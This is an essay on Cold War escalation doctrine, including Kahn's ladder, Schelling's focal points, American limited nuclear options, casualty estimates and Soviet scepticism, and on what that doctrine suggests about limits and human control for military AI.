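# Cold War Escalation Doctrine as a Guide to Limits on Military AI

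## Escalation ladders, limited nuclear options and military AI

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. From the 1960s to the 1980s, American strategists developed a doctrine for controlling it in a war with the Soviet Union. They hoped that the two sides could escalate in steps, pause between steps to bargain, and stop well short of mutual destruction. Soviet planners mostly doubted that a nuclear war would stay within such limits, and no nuclear war has tested the doctrine. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, propose targets and steer weapons. Some people who study the risks have returned to Cold War doctrine for guidance, but they disagree about how much of it still holds.

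### Kahn's ladder

The best-known picture of controlled escalation comes from *On Escalation* (1965) by Herman Kahn, a former RAND Corporation strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute. Kahn imagined conflict as a ladder that runs from a minor crisis to all-out nuclear war. Each rung is a kind of action that both sides can distinguish from the rungs above and below it. In 1960, Kahn had written as though escalation would probably run out of control. According to Prospect magazine, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 changed the outlook because it suggested that leaders could manage a nuclear confrontation step by step, at least early on.

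Kahn's ladder has 44 rungs in seven groups, separated by six thresholds. A threshold, or firebreak, is a line that both sides see as marking a difference in kind, such as the first use of a nuclear weapon. Kahn calls an attack or war "central" if it reaches the superpowers' homelands.

| Group | Rungs | Threshold crossed on entering it |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | (none) |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Don't rock the boat |
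| Intense crises | 10–20 | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | No nuclear use |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Central sanctuary |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Central war |
| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | City targeting |

The Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* reproduces Kahn's descriptions of the rungs, which vary widely in severity. At rung 5, a show of force, one side makes clear by its actions that violence is thinkable. Rung 12 is a large conventional war, with heavy casualties on both sides, in which neither uses its nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. At rung 26, an attacker strikes the enemy's homeland but aims at an empty desert or a mountain top, so that the damage is unmistakable and nobody dies. At rung 39, the two sides destroy each other's cities, one at a time, in a contest of resolve. The ladder ends at rung 44 with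 "spasm" war, which is fought without calculation.

Kahn placed rung 15, "barely nuclear war", below the "no nuclear use" threshold even though a nuclear weapon explodes. He had in mind an accidental or unauthorised explosion, or a deliberate one that the attacker tries to pass off as unintentional, and he presumed that both sides would accept it as an isolated episode. Whether a side has crossed the threshold therefore depends on what each government believes about the other's intentions, not only on the explosion itself.

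Kahn warned his readers against taking the ladder literally. In a passage reprinted in *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of excerpts (Wohlstetter, 2010), he introduces it as a "methodological device" for listing a strategist's options and writes that many paths lead from a low-level crisis to all-out war, "none of which are necessarily or inexorably to be followed". The Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) likewise reports that he meant the ladder as an aid to understanding, not a rigid template for every crisis. In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, explains that states can therefore skip rungs or climb down as well as up, and that two adversaries can stand on different rungs at the same moment.

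The order of the rungs was provisional too. Kahn put limited attacks on an enemy's population at rung 29, but thought they would belong much higher in a crisis of the mid-1960s. He also compared escalation to a department store lift serving seven floors, each with its own range of options. He conceded that the upper part of the ladder assumed rational leaders and dealt badly with ambiguity and uncertainty. This is a large concession, because anyone who had to use the ladder would be doing so under those conditions.

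*On Escalation* argues that a side is deterred from escalating mainly by fear of the opponent's reaction, or overreaction, rather than by the drawbacks of the step itself. Either side could usually win by raising its effort if the other did not respond. Kahn also used the idea of escalation dominance, the ability to do better than the opponent at the next rung, which gives the opponent reason not to climb. In a book published in 1984, after his death, he used it as the standard for judging American strategic forces, because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe as well as itself.

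### Limits that both sides can see

The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the usual explanation of why two enemies would settle on the same stopping place, which fear of the next rung does not explain. He argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966) that people who cannot talk to each other can still coordinate if one solution stands out from the rest. Schelling asked a group of people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon's only advantage over a time like 12:20 is that each person expects the other to think of it.

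Enemies at war share an interest in keeping the war limited, but they have little chance to negotiate and no court to enforce a bargain. Schelling argued that they can still observe a limit if it is conspicuous enough for both to recognise unprompted, such as a river, a national border, or the difference between using a class of weapon and not using it. In his example of poison gas in the Second World War, the belligerents could keep to a rule of "no gas" on the battlefield without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have required an understanding about how much, where and against whom, and any figure would have looked arbitrary.

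Kahn thought the same of the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Once a war had begun, he wrote, no other line was "so clear, so sanctified by convention, so ratified by emotion". Alain Enthoven, a Pentagon official whom Kahn quotes, called it a firebreak that both combatants could recognise if they wanted to. Kahn even saw merit in artificial limits, because the more artificial a limit is, the clearer it tends to be.

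A limit of this kind breaks easily. Kahn expected that two or three uses of nuclear weapons would weaken the threshold until it no longer restrained further use in a serious dispute, and he feared the second or third use more than the first. He argued that customs are hard to restore once states have broken them, so each side should be anxious to preserve whatever thresholds exist. Schelling's reasoning sets a demanding test for limits on military AI, because even a sensible rule will work only if the opponent can recognise the line and notice when someone crosses it.

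### American policy from 1962 to 1981

American governments took up these ideas in stages. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, first did so publicly in a June 1962 speech at the University of Michigan. In *The No-Cities Doctrine*, McNamara (1962) named the enemy's forces, rather than its civilian population, as the principal target in a nuclear war, with enough weapons held in reserve to destroy Soviet society if Moscow struck American cities. The speech caused a furor, and McNamara soon played the idea down, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *McNamara's "No Cities" Speech* (2011) recounts.

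Richard Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242) in January 1974, making the limited nuclear option official policy. A limited nuclear option is a prepared plan for a small strike that spares other targets and leaves the opponent a reason to stop. According to a memorandum in *National Security Policy*, a volume of official records, no president had previously given guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had drawn up the only options.

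Jimmy Carter followed with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) on 25 July 1980. The text, reproduced in the State Department's *Presidential Directive/NSC–59*, added a requirement that staffs be able to design new nuclear strikes at short notice during a war, using the latest intelligence. Ronald Reagan replaced it in October 1981 with *National Security Decision Directive Number 13* (NSDD-13), which raised the stated aim by declaring that the United States "must prevail" if deterrence failed. Planners still had to hold back attacks on Soviet leaders and industry for a long period, so that Moscow would have something left to save by ending the war.

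The war plans lagged far behind the directives. In *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, the historian William Burr (2020) shows that the military staff in Nebraska who wrote the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the master plan for nuclear war, worked with little civilian scrutiny. The version that took effect in early 1976, two years after NSDM-242, contained no limited strikes. Plans that supposedly spared cities would have destroyed them. Civilian officials took years to find this out and gained some control over the process only in the mid-1980s. Anyone who borrows from this doctrine is therefore borrowing mostly from what presidents asked for, rather than from plans they could have carried out.

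The directives also allowed for decisions that left no time to pause. Burr notes that the 1974 targeting guidance permitted preemption, or striking first in the belief that an enemy attack is imminent. PD-59 included preparations for launch under attack, which officials often called launch on warning. This meant firing missiles after detecting an enemy launch but before the warheads landed. Carter's stated policy was not to rely on it. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) records that his National Security Council staff still objected to having the option in the plans and thought it "operationally a very dangerous thing".

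### Three military uses of AI

PD-59's drafters hoped that advanced reconnaissance would find Soviet forces on the move, so that commanders could strike them, check the damage and choose again, a cycle they called "look-shoot-look". Armed forces now give the targeting and planning parts of this work to decision-support AI, software that analyses fresh intelligence, proposes targets or drafts options for people who decide.

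Decision-support AI is in use. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon has used AI in recent operations, most notably to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran. A person still makes the decision in such a system, and the danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook errors it has not flagged.

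An autonomous weapon removes that person from the individual attack. Once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons have served in narrow roles for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can engage incoming missiles automatically, and the Israeli Harpy drone searches an area for radar emitters and dives into them. Neither needs modern AI, but machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data, widens the range of targets a weapon can recognise and the range of places where commanders might trust such a weapon.

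The remaining use is in nuclear command, which includes early warning, communications, planning, network protection and, at the extreme, the launch decision. Automation in this area predates the current AI boom. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes the Soviet system Perimeter. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders. Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

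In 2026 the nuclear uses of AI are the least advanced of the three in the United States. Scharre and Depp write that they are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence, operations and office work, though work continues on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. Since 2022 the United States has promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to begin or end nuclear use. This is a form of human control, which requires that a person with enough time and information decide on a given use of force.

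These uses matter to escalation even when no nuclear weapon is involved. Johnson points out in a Modern War Institute essay that adversaries have no shared understanding of where AI-enabled weapons belong on the Cold War ladder. A state that sends a drone swarm to hunt for mobile missile launchers might see this as an ordinary conventional operation, around rung 12, while the state that owns the launchers might see it as the start of a disarming strike. Strategists call the likely result inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on its opponent.

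### Whether the doctrine still applies

American nuclear planners have acted as though the doctrine carries over from one generation of technology to the next. The National Security Archive traces the influence of NSDM-242 and PD-59 as far as George W. Bush's presidency, when official guidance still sought to avoid an "all-or-nothing" reply to a nuclear attack. On AI, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* comes closest to this position. Its main variable is an old one, second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. States that are confident of this capability have little reason to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces, while states that fear losing it have more. This is a good argument that Cold War reasoning about preventing nuclear war still applies, but it does not directly support the hope that a nuclear war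 could be stopped once it had begun.

Others think that machine speed alone makes the escalation ladder useless. The pause between rungs has to fit inside the decision cycle, the time from sensing an event to acting on it, including any human review, and AI shortens that time. Neither Johnson nor an essay from CSIS, a Washington think tank, goes that far. Johnson expects AI to leave leaders fewer options and less time for de-escalation, but he still finds the ladder useful for thinking about a crisis between nuclear powers. The CSIS essay suggests that future crises may not follow the ladder's orderly steps at all, but it attributes this to disinformation, blurred lines between nuclear and conventional forces, and the spread of power to regional nuclear states.

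Another option is to drop the rungs and keep the fixed thresholds. Scharre and Depp's main recommendation fits this view, though they do not present their work as a verdict on Kahn. In 2024 they urged nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over nuclear weapons, and that November China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep that control. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step, with much work still to do. The commitment has the simplicity that Schelling looked for, since "no machine decides" leaves less to haggle over than "machines decide some things". However, it is much harder to observe than the nuclear threshold. Every government would know within hours that someone had used a nuclear weapon, but a rival has no obvious way to tell whether a person or a program decided to fire.

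## The case that a nuclear war could be kept limited

Kahn and Schelling explained how two enemies might recognise a stopping place. The officials who turned such ideas into American policy in the 1970s began with a more practical worry: the existing war plans were so destructive that nobody, including the president, could easily believe he would use them.

### Why an all-or-nothing plan was not credible

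*The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* (Burr, 2005) describes the five ways Richard Nixon could attack the Soviet Union and other communist countries under the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) in 1971. The smallest attack needed about 3,200 bombs and warheads, and the largest about 4,200. Nixon could spare a particular country, or the command posts in Moscow and Beijing, but the plan contained no small attack. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, called the plan the "horror strategy" and feared that a president with no smaller option would be paralysed in a crisis.

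Threats on this scale had been easier to believe when the United States was far stronger. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union had enough missiles in hardened silos and on submarines that it could destroy the United States even after an American attack. A 1972 analysis estimated that an all-out exchange begun by Moscow would kill 123 million Americans and 82 million Soviet citizens. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, cited those figures in a 1977 report. That report and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977) are now declassified.

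James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973 to 1975, made the case publicly in his annual report of March 1974. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options* (2006) reprints the main passages. Schlesinger wrote that American officials found it hard to believe they would destroy Soviet cities in reply to a limited attack on military targets, so they could not be certain an opponent would believe it. He wanted the president to have options "other than suicide or surrender". On this view, a smaller threat deters better than a larger one because a president might carry it out.

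The Joint Chiefs of Staff also argued by elimination. The United States had once hoped to protect its people by destroying Soviet nuclear forces before they could be used. Submarines and hardened silos had made this impossible, and a 1972 treaty restricted defences against missiles. If deterrence failed, the only remaining way to limit American deaths was to persuade Moscow to stop. The Joint Chiefs called this "the most promising means of limiting damage", but they were comparing it with hopeless alternatives, not estimating its chance of success.

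### How a limited option would work

The declassified version of the Joint Chiefs' paper leaves out the individual options but explains how planners expected them to work. *War Termination Concepts and Political, Economic and Military Targeting* (Dornan, Earle and colleagues, 1978), a study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, supplies much of the remaining detail. Suppose that Soviet forces have invaded an American ally and the ally's conventional defences are failing.

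The president would first put the rest of the American nuclear force on alert, to discourage a Soviet reply and to be ready for one, but from Moscow this would look much like preparation for a large attack. He would then order a small strike, planned in advance, on a few fixed targets. Kahn's rung 26 allowed for a shot at an empty desert, but Dornan and colleagues wanted the strike to be more than a demonstration. It might stall the invasion or destroy something Soviet leaders valued.

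Planners intended the strike to spare the Soviet high command and the systems it used to assess an attack, so that Moscow could see that the strike was small and hold back its own forces. Dornan and colleagues also ruled out destroying any city of 100,000 people or more, cutting off essential services for ten days or more, and any attack that Moscow could reasonably mistake for an attempt to disarm it.

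Before the strike, the United States would send Moscow a message stating the strike's limited aim. Brown's 1977 report mentions the direct link between the two capitals as one channel. Together, the message and the strike had to send two conflicting signals, that the United States was willing to fight a nuclear war and that it wanted this one to end. Kissinger told colleagues in 1973 that he wanted the Soviets to think the situation might get out of hand, but also wanted to persuade them not to let that happen.

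Washington would then pause and watch. Dornan and colleagues list four possible Soviet replies: a larger attack, an attack of about the same size, a smaller one, or an end to the fighting. An unrestrained attack or no nuclear reply would be easy to interpret. A restrained reply would be much harder, because the same few explosions might mean that Moscow was ready to settle or prepared to continue. Dornan and colleagues therefore expected frequent pauses for political assessment.

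During the pause, the United States would offer terms, which would have to be modest, roughly a return to the position before the war, because an enemy facing demands for surrender has no reason to respect limits. Dornan and colleagues thought threats alone would probably not be enough, because making an enemy undo what he has already done is harder than preventing it. They wanted Washington to offer inducements as well.

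Schlesinger planned, as McNamara had proposed in 1962, to hold back the force that could destroy Soviet cities throughout a war, because an attacker who destroys a city can no longer bargain with it. The force held in reserve would provide "intrawar deterrence", meaning deterrence that continues after fighting has started.

### Escalation dominance

The reserve protects cities, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union would decline to answer a small strike with a slightly larger one. American planners relied on escalation dominance to deter that response. The Pentagon-led study group behind NSDM-242 wanted options that Moscow would find difficult to match in kind and "disadvantageous to escalate". The Joint Chiefs wanted no gap in American capabilities at any level of conflict where an enemy might expect to succeed. The drafters of PD-59 took the same approach under the name "countervailing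 strategy". They wanted forces and command systems that would last through a long war, so that Soviet leaders could not expect to win by escalating the war or prolonging it.

Kahn argued at a hearing of the Joint Committee on Defense Production, published as *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976), that the side that seems confident in its forces has the advantage in a confrontation. Each side tells the other that nothing at stake is worth a nuclear war, and that one of them must therefore be reasonable, "and it isn't going to be me". Seeming confident helps even if the confidence is unjustified, because a mistaken belief in victory could destroy both countries as surely as a correct one.

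Colin Gray, a British-born strategist who worked with Kahn at the Hudson Institute, thought small strikes and careful messages were not enough. He argued that a president whose country could not survive the next round of strikes would be deterred by his own threat and would probably be the first to back down. In *Victory Is Possible* (1980), Gray and Keith Payne therefore called for a strategy of targeting the Soviet state's means of political control and protecting Americans with missile and civil defences. They thought this might hold American casualties to about 20 million and make American threats more credible.

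Gray's argument is the most consistent version of escalation dominance, and it shows that a country must be prepared to fight and survive a large nuclear exchange to make the threat of a small strike believable. But only one side can be ahead at a given rung, and the weaker side may fire early instead of giving way. Drell and von Hippel (1976) raised this objection in *Limited Nuclear War* to the accurate silo-destroying missiles that Schlesinger wanted. Soviet leaders facing such weapons would have reason to launch their own missiles early in a crisis rather than risk losing them in their silos.

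### Why leaders might stop after the first use

A less demanding argument relies on fear. Sceptics believe that fear of uncontrolled escalation keeps governments from starting a nuclear war. In *Can Nuclear War Stay Limited?*, Costlow (2023), a former Pentagon official, asks why the same fear should stop restraining them after the first explosion, when the danger is far more vivid and any hope of an easy victory has probably gone. Kahn similarly predicted in 1965 that the first use would frighten attacker and defender so badly that they would very probably agree to a ceasefire almost at once.

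Schelling gave a reason that depends less on emotion. He told an interviewer in 1986 that a government expecting an all-out war would not begin with a small strike, because that would waste its chance to start the big war on its own terms. A small strike is therefore evidence that the attacker does not intend a large one. This inference is good if the victim can see what has been hit. It fails for a small strike on radars or command posts, which might well be the opening move of a large attack, and this is a further reason not to strike them.

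Others argued that Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep a nuclear war limited. Costlow quotes the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in 1985 that Soviet leaders would keep a tight hold on their weapons because losing control could cost the party its rule. Wohlstetter said they might threaten to lose control, but in past crises they had quickly shown that they had no intention of doing so. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defense secretary, told the 1976 hearing that the Russians were careful students of Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist who held that war makes sense only as a means to a political end. Nitze could imagine them attacking important military targets at first and sparing cities if they thought war was unavoidable.

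One weakness of the argument from fear is that a frightened leader can safely do nothing in peacetime, but after a nuclear strike he may lose his missiles to the next one if he waits. William Foster, a former head of the US arms control agency, warned in a statement for the 1976 hearing that vulnerable missiles would create strong pressure to fire first. Costlow accepts that the instinct to survive can push a leader either way, and claims only that the sceptics have no grounds for ruling out restraint.

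He also argues that pessimism could be self-fulfilling. Leaders who were sure that any nuclear war would become total would have reason to build forces for a first strike and to use them as early as possible, perhaps in a crisis before any fighting began. This may be the best argument for leaving the question open, since it applies even to a government that thinks restraint is unlikely.

### What the method requires

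A limited option depends on a chain of conditions, and American officials doubted several of them at the time.

- Leaders on both sides must survive and remain in charge. A Pentagon study requested by the White House in 1969 found that American command centres lacked the combination of survivability and capability needed to run a limited strategic war.
- Communications must work, both between each leader and his forces and between the two capitals. Brown's 1977 report conceded that nobody had yet found an acceptable way for the president, the diplomats and the military commands to work together as events unfolded.
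- Warning systems must be able to tell a small attack from a large one. In 1973 General John Meyer, head of the Strategic Air Command, doubted that the Soviets would see "as limited" any attack of more than a few missiles, particularly in a crisis.
- Forces must obey restraint. Crews who are under attack, or expect to be, must hold their fire until ordered to shoot and stop when told to.
- The opponent must read the signal as it was meant. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, warned in 1973 that Moscow could slide into escalation by misunderstanding what it saw.
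- Allies must not send contradictory messages, a condition that Dornan and colleagues added because NATO governments would have their own views about a nuclear war in Europe.

The conditions are hard to meet together, even if each seems likely to hold. Six independent conditions that each had a 90 per cent chance of holding would all hold only about half the time. In a real war the conditions would not be independent, because a strike that killed a leader might also cut his communications.

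Costlow names three political conditions for keeping a nuclear war limited. Both governments must believe that a nuclear war can be limited, both must prefer a limited war to an unlimited one, and each must sense that the other may think the same. He regards these conditions as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The Joint Chiefs admitted in 1977 that they had no hard evidence on whether Soviet doctrine included limited nuclear use or would adapt to it, and Soviet officials publicly rejected the idea.

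### The dispute over casualties

Schlesinger's argument also assumed that a strike on military targets would kill few enough people for the victim to regard it as limited. In March 1974 he told a Senate subcommittee that a Soviet attack on American military targets might kill "hundreds of thousands" of civilians, compared with tens or hundreds of millions in an all-out war. Senator Clifford Case asked for the basis of the estimate. Schlesinger returned in September with a computer-calculated estimate of about 800,000 deaths from an attack on all 1,054 American missile silos.

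Congress's Office of Technology Assessment asked a panel of experts, including the physicist Sidney Drell, to review the Pentagon's estimates of deaths. The panel reported in February 1975 that they were substantially too low. It said the Pentagon had paid too little attention to the intermediate and long-term effects of the explosions and had assumed extensive civil defence. The attack the Pentagon modelled was also "evidently not designed to maximize destruction" of the missiles it was aimed at. The panel asked for estimates of military damage alongside the deaths, since it is easy to produce a low death toll by assuming an attack that would achieve nothing militarily.

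The Pentagon's new estimates followed in July 1975. The table combines figures from Drell and von Hippel with others printed by the Joint Committee on Defense Production. A megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT, and a kiloton is a thousandth of that.

| Soviet attack | Estimated US deaths | Military effect |
|---|---|---|
| One 1-megaton warhead on each silo (September 1974 estimate) | 800,000 | Not given |
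| Two 550-kiloton warheads on each silo | 5.6 million | 42% of silos destroyed |
| Two 3-megaton warheads on each silo | 18.3 million | 80% of silos destroyed |
| Two 1-megaton warheads on each silo, plus 46 bomber bases and 2 submarine bases | 16.3 million | 57% of land-based missiles, 60% of bombers caught on the ground and 90% of missile submarines in port destroyed |
| One 200-kiloton warhead on each of five airlift bases | 70,000 | Not given |

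Most deaths in the silo attacks would come from radioactive fallout, because the silos are in thinly populated country. Fallout makes the toll hard to control or predict. Drell and von Hippel report that ground bursts could cause four times as many fallout deaths as air bursts, and that one attack would produce three times as many casualties with typical March winds as with June winds. Pentagon analysts had assumed that about 60 per cent of Americans would reach the best shelter in their area and that people would stay under cover for 30 days. In the committee's table, estimated deaths from an attack on silos, bomber bases and submarine bases range from 3.2 million to 16.3 million, depending on the type of burst, the pattern of attack and the quality of shelter. The share of military targets destroyed hardly changes across these estimates.

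Drell and von Hippel concluded that no strike could do militarily significant damage to American strategic forces without killing very large numbers of civilians. Even the heaviest attack on the silos would not disarm the United States, because more than 200 land-based missiles would remain, along with the submarines and bombers. Later work gave little reason to lower the casualty estimates. *Casualties Due to Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* estimates that a 100-megaton attack on strategic nuclear targets would kill 3 million people if analysts count only blast, and between 6 and 19 million if they include the fires.

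These numbers are a strong objection to calling any attack on a whole missile force "limited". They are a weaker objection to the options that Dornan and colleagues had in mind, which involved a few carefully chosen targets. Drell and von Hippel themselves suggested that a president who wanted a small response could strike an air base, a naval base or a supply depot. The five airlift bases in the Pentagon's estimates are an example, since destroying them would slow American reinforcements to a war in Europe. Yet even that attack would kill an estimated 70,000 people, or as many as 210,000 with larger warheads. Military bases also tend to have people living nearby. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's 1979 report *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a strike on Griffiss Air Force Base in New York State would put nearly 200,000 people at risk from the immediate effects alone.

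A limited strike would therefore have to be a handful of warheads aimed at targets well away from cities. General Meyer had arrived at a similar maximum when he considered what Soviet leaders would recognise as limited.

### "Could" and "probably would"

Costlow separates the claim that a nuclear war could stay limited from the claim that it probably would. Kahn and Kissinger leaned towards the second. In 1957 Kissinger predicted that both sides would "grasp at every excuse" to avoid an all-out war. Schelling said that escalation to a huge intercontinental war was "certainly not" inevitable and doubted that even a regional nuclear war would go that far. Many of the people responsible for the policy were less hopeful. Brown told Congress in January 1981 that he was "highly skeptical" that anyone could control escalation after a limited exchange. Dornan and colleagues thought it "perhaps even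 likely" that a limited strike would escalate the war instead of ending it.

They still supported limited options despite these doubts, because their case depended only on the weaker claim. Schlesinger argued that even a small probability of ending a nuclear war early, without large-scale damage to cities, was worth preserving. Brown thought giving up the attempt would be a serious abdication of responsibility. The study group behind NSDM-242 offered no guarantee of success but said the stakes justified pursuing the approach when nothing clearly better was available.

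The argument is sound if preparing for a limited war does not make nuclear war much more likely. Suppose preparation raises the chance of stopping a nuclear war early from zero to one in ten. The risk of an all-out war then falls, unless preparation also makes the first use of nuclear weapons at least 11 per cent more likely. A modest increase in the temptation to use nuclear weapons would therefore cancel the benefit, even before counting the deaths in the limited wars themselves.

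Opponents of limited nuclear options thought they would weaken deterrence. Foster told a 1976 hearing that the "illusion" of a controlled nuclear war made its consequences seem less unacceptable. State Department planners had warned Kissinger in December 1973 about overconfidence in nuclear escalation. Kissinger wrote on their paper, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it." Schlesinger maintained that limited options discouraged nuclear war because an enemy would believe the threat and no longer be tempted to test it.

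Kahn accepted that one measure can strengthen deterrence in some situations and weaken it in others. He was willing to weaken deterrence of a surprise attack on cities, which he thought was stronger than necessary, if this strengthened deterrence where a war was more likely to begin. Present-day supporters make a related judgement. In proceedings published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), which Gray helped to found and where Costlow works, one speaker argued that the United States can no longer plan against only one nuclear equal and needs "limited, graduated, flexible options" because it must now deter a wider range of attacks.

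## Why Soviet planners doubted that limits would hold

The American method depended on Soviet cooperation, which Soviet officials said for years they would never give. They insisted that any nuclear war between the superpowers would become total. A government has reason to say this even if it doesn't believe it, because the claim discourages the other side from using nuclear weapons first. One way to judge how firmly Soviet planners held this view is to compare their public statements with what they taught their officers and what they admitted after the Cold War.

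Most of the evidence about Soviet planners' private views comes from John Hines, a former US Army officer who interviewed retired Soviet generals, missile designers and Communist Party officials in the early 1990s. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) compares their answers with American assessments from the time. His best-informed source was General Andrian Danilevich, who served from 1964 to 1990 on the General Staff, which planned Soviet wars, and directed the writing of its top-secret strategy manual.

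### Public statements

James Schlesinger announced his policy of limited nuclear options in January 1974. *Research and Analytical Evaluation of the Soviet Union and Modernization of Nuclear* (Rothenberg 1982), a study for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, describes the Soviet response. East European commentators attacked the policy first, and the Soviet press did not discuss it directly until April. Senior Soviet officials left the subject to academics and military writers, who argued that whatever Washington called a nuclear strike, "the final result would be the same: total destruction".

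The best Soviet argument was that nobody could expect the Soviet Union to hold its missiles in reserve while the United States was trying to destroy them. Georgy Arbatov, who ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States, and his co-author A. Arbatov pointed out in 1975 that Schlesinger's limited strikes would aim mainly at those missiles. This is a serious objection to attacks on missile silos, but a weaker one to a strike on a few airfields or depots.

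Soviet writers also argued that a country under attack could not tell missiles aimed at military bases from missiles aimed at cities. They quoted testimony to the US Congress that an attack on a single air base might kill 10.3 million Americans, but avoided discussing how many Soviet civilians an American strike would kill.

Rothenberg thinks the campaign had more to do with freedom of action than with whether a nuclear war could stay limited. Soviet leaders believed their growing arsenal had made American nuclear threats unusable. If the United States could fire a few weapons without starting a general war, Moscow would have to choose between backing down and starting that war itself. Alongside the campaign, Moscow therefore tried to stop the weapons that would make limited strikes practical. In June 1975 Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, called for a ban on new types of weapons of mass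 destruction, and Soviet officials later applied the idea to the Trident submarine, the B-1 bomber and the cruise missile.

Soviet public statements were just as absolute in the early 1980s. Skaggs and three serving American officers collect examples in *Surprise And Preemption In Soviet Nuclear Strategy* (1983). Brezhnev told Der Spiegel in 1981 that a nuclear war would "inevitably and inescapably assume a worldwide character". General Vladimir Tolubko, head of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that even short-range battlefield weapons would set off an exchange of both sides' entire arsenals.

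In June 1982 Brezhnev pledged that the Soviet Union would not be the first to use nuclear weapons. Skaggs doubted the pledge because Soviet military writers were still discussing how to win a nuclear war. But Danilevich told Hines that the rejection of first use was serious. According to a Soviet military journal in January 1975, the armed forces were under political instructions not to use nuclear weapons first.

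The pledge left a large gap, however, because Soviet officers distinguished between starting a nuclear war and preempting an enemy who was about to start one. The distinction is clear in principle, but in a crisis it depends entirely on reading the other side's preparations correctly. The pledge would not protect a government that had decided to wait if its rival wrongly believed an attack was imminent.

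### What Soviet officers learned

Soviet doctrine was less absolute than the propaganda. Soviet academics publicly denied that limits were possible during the same years that the Voroshilov lectures were given at the General Staff Academy, 1973 to 1975. These lectures are the best evidence of what senior officers learned. According to Hines, they ruled out a preemptive attack on the United States but left preemption open in Europe. If NATO used a few nuclear weapons there, Soviet forces would reply in kind and would not be the first to carry the nuclear war beyond the region. The lecturers still warned that limited use would not last long. They thought limits would probably fail, but they had not decided to ignore them.

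Published Soviet military writing allowed less room for restraint. V. Ye. Savkin, a Soviet theorist whom Skaggs quotes, held that the forces available at the beginning of a nuclear war would largely decide its course and outcome. The standard Soviet text on offensive operations ruled out any delay in destroying the enemy's nuclear weapons, and so ruled out the pause on which a limited war depends.

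Many senior commanders had fought in the Second World War, and their memories of it reinforced the theory. They associated waiting with the German surprise attack of 1941. Marshal Andrei Grechko, defence minister until 1976, reportedly said that he did not want to repeat the mistakes of 1941 by waiting for the enemy to hit him on the head.

### From preemption to launch under attack

In the 1960s the Soviet Union also had a practical reason to fire first. Danilevich told Hines that early missiles were kept unfueled, with their warheads stored separately. Crews needed five or six hours to fuel them and another two or three to fit the warheads. An American attack would arrive long before they finished, so Soviet planners saw little chance of retaliating and relied on preemption.

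Tests at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, added to the worry. Between 1964 and 1966 the General Staff placed real missiles in silos and set off conventional explosives nearby to imitate nuclear explosions at ground level. Vitalii Tsygichko, an analyst who took part, said that in some kinds of ground a shock from a kilometre away could push a silo three metres out of the earth. Soviet officers assumed that American scientists had learned the same thing. When satellite photographs showed American silos close together and thinly covered, the General Staff concluded that the United States did not expect those missiles to survive an attack and must therefore intend to fire them first.

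The conclusion rested on the false assumption that both sides used the same standard for a destroyed missile. American planners counted a missile as destroyed only if the damage was permanent and visible to satellites, while Soviet planners counted it as destroyed if it could not be launched for some hours. The two sides therefore disagreed about what a silo needed to withstand. For the next two decades, Soviet officials still routinely described American land-based missiles as first-strike weapons.

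Better equipment gradually gave Soviet leaders an alternative to firing first. First-generation missiles took 20 to 30 minutes to launch after a command, but by the mid-1970s the delay had fallen to about one minute. Several witnesses agree that launch times fell sharply. Only one of them, General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, said that an order from Moscow could reach every launch site on Soviet territory in 13 seconds.

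Political leaders had meanwhile begun to turn against preemption. At a Defence Council meeting in July 1969, Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, argued for forces that could retaliate after an American attack. Hines's witnesses date the shift towards launch under attack from that meeting. The Soviets called launch under attack a "retaliatory-meeting strike", because their missiles would pass the American ones in flight. It became feasible in the mid-1970s, once the Soviet Union had long-range warning radars, early-warning satellites and automated communications.

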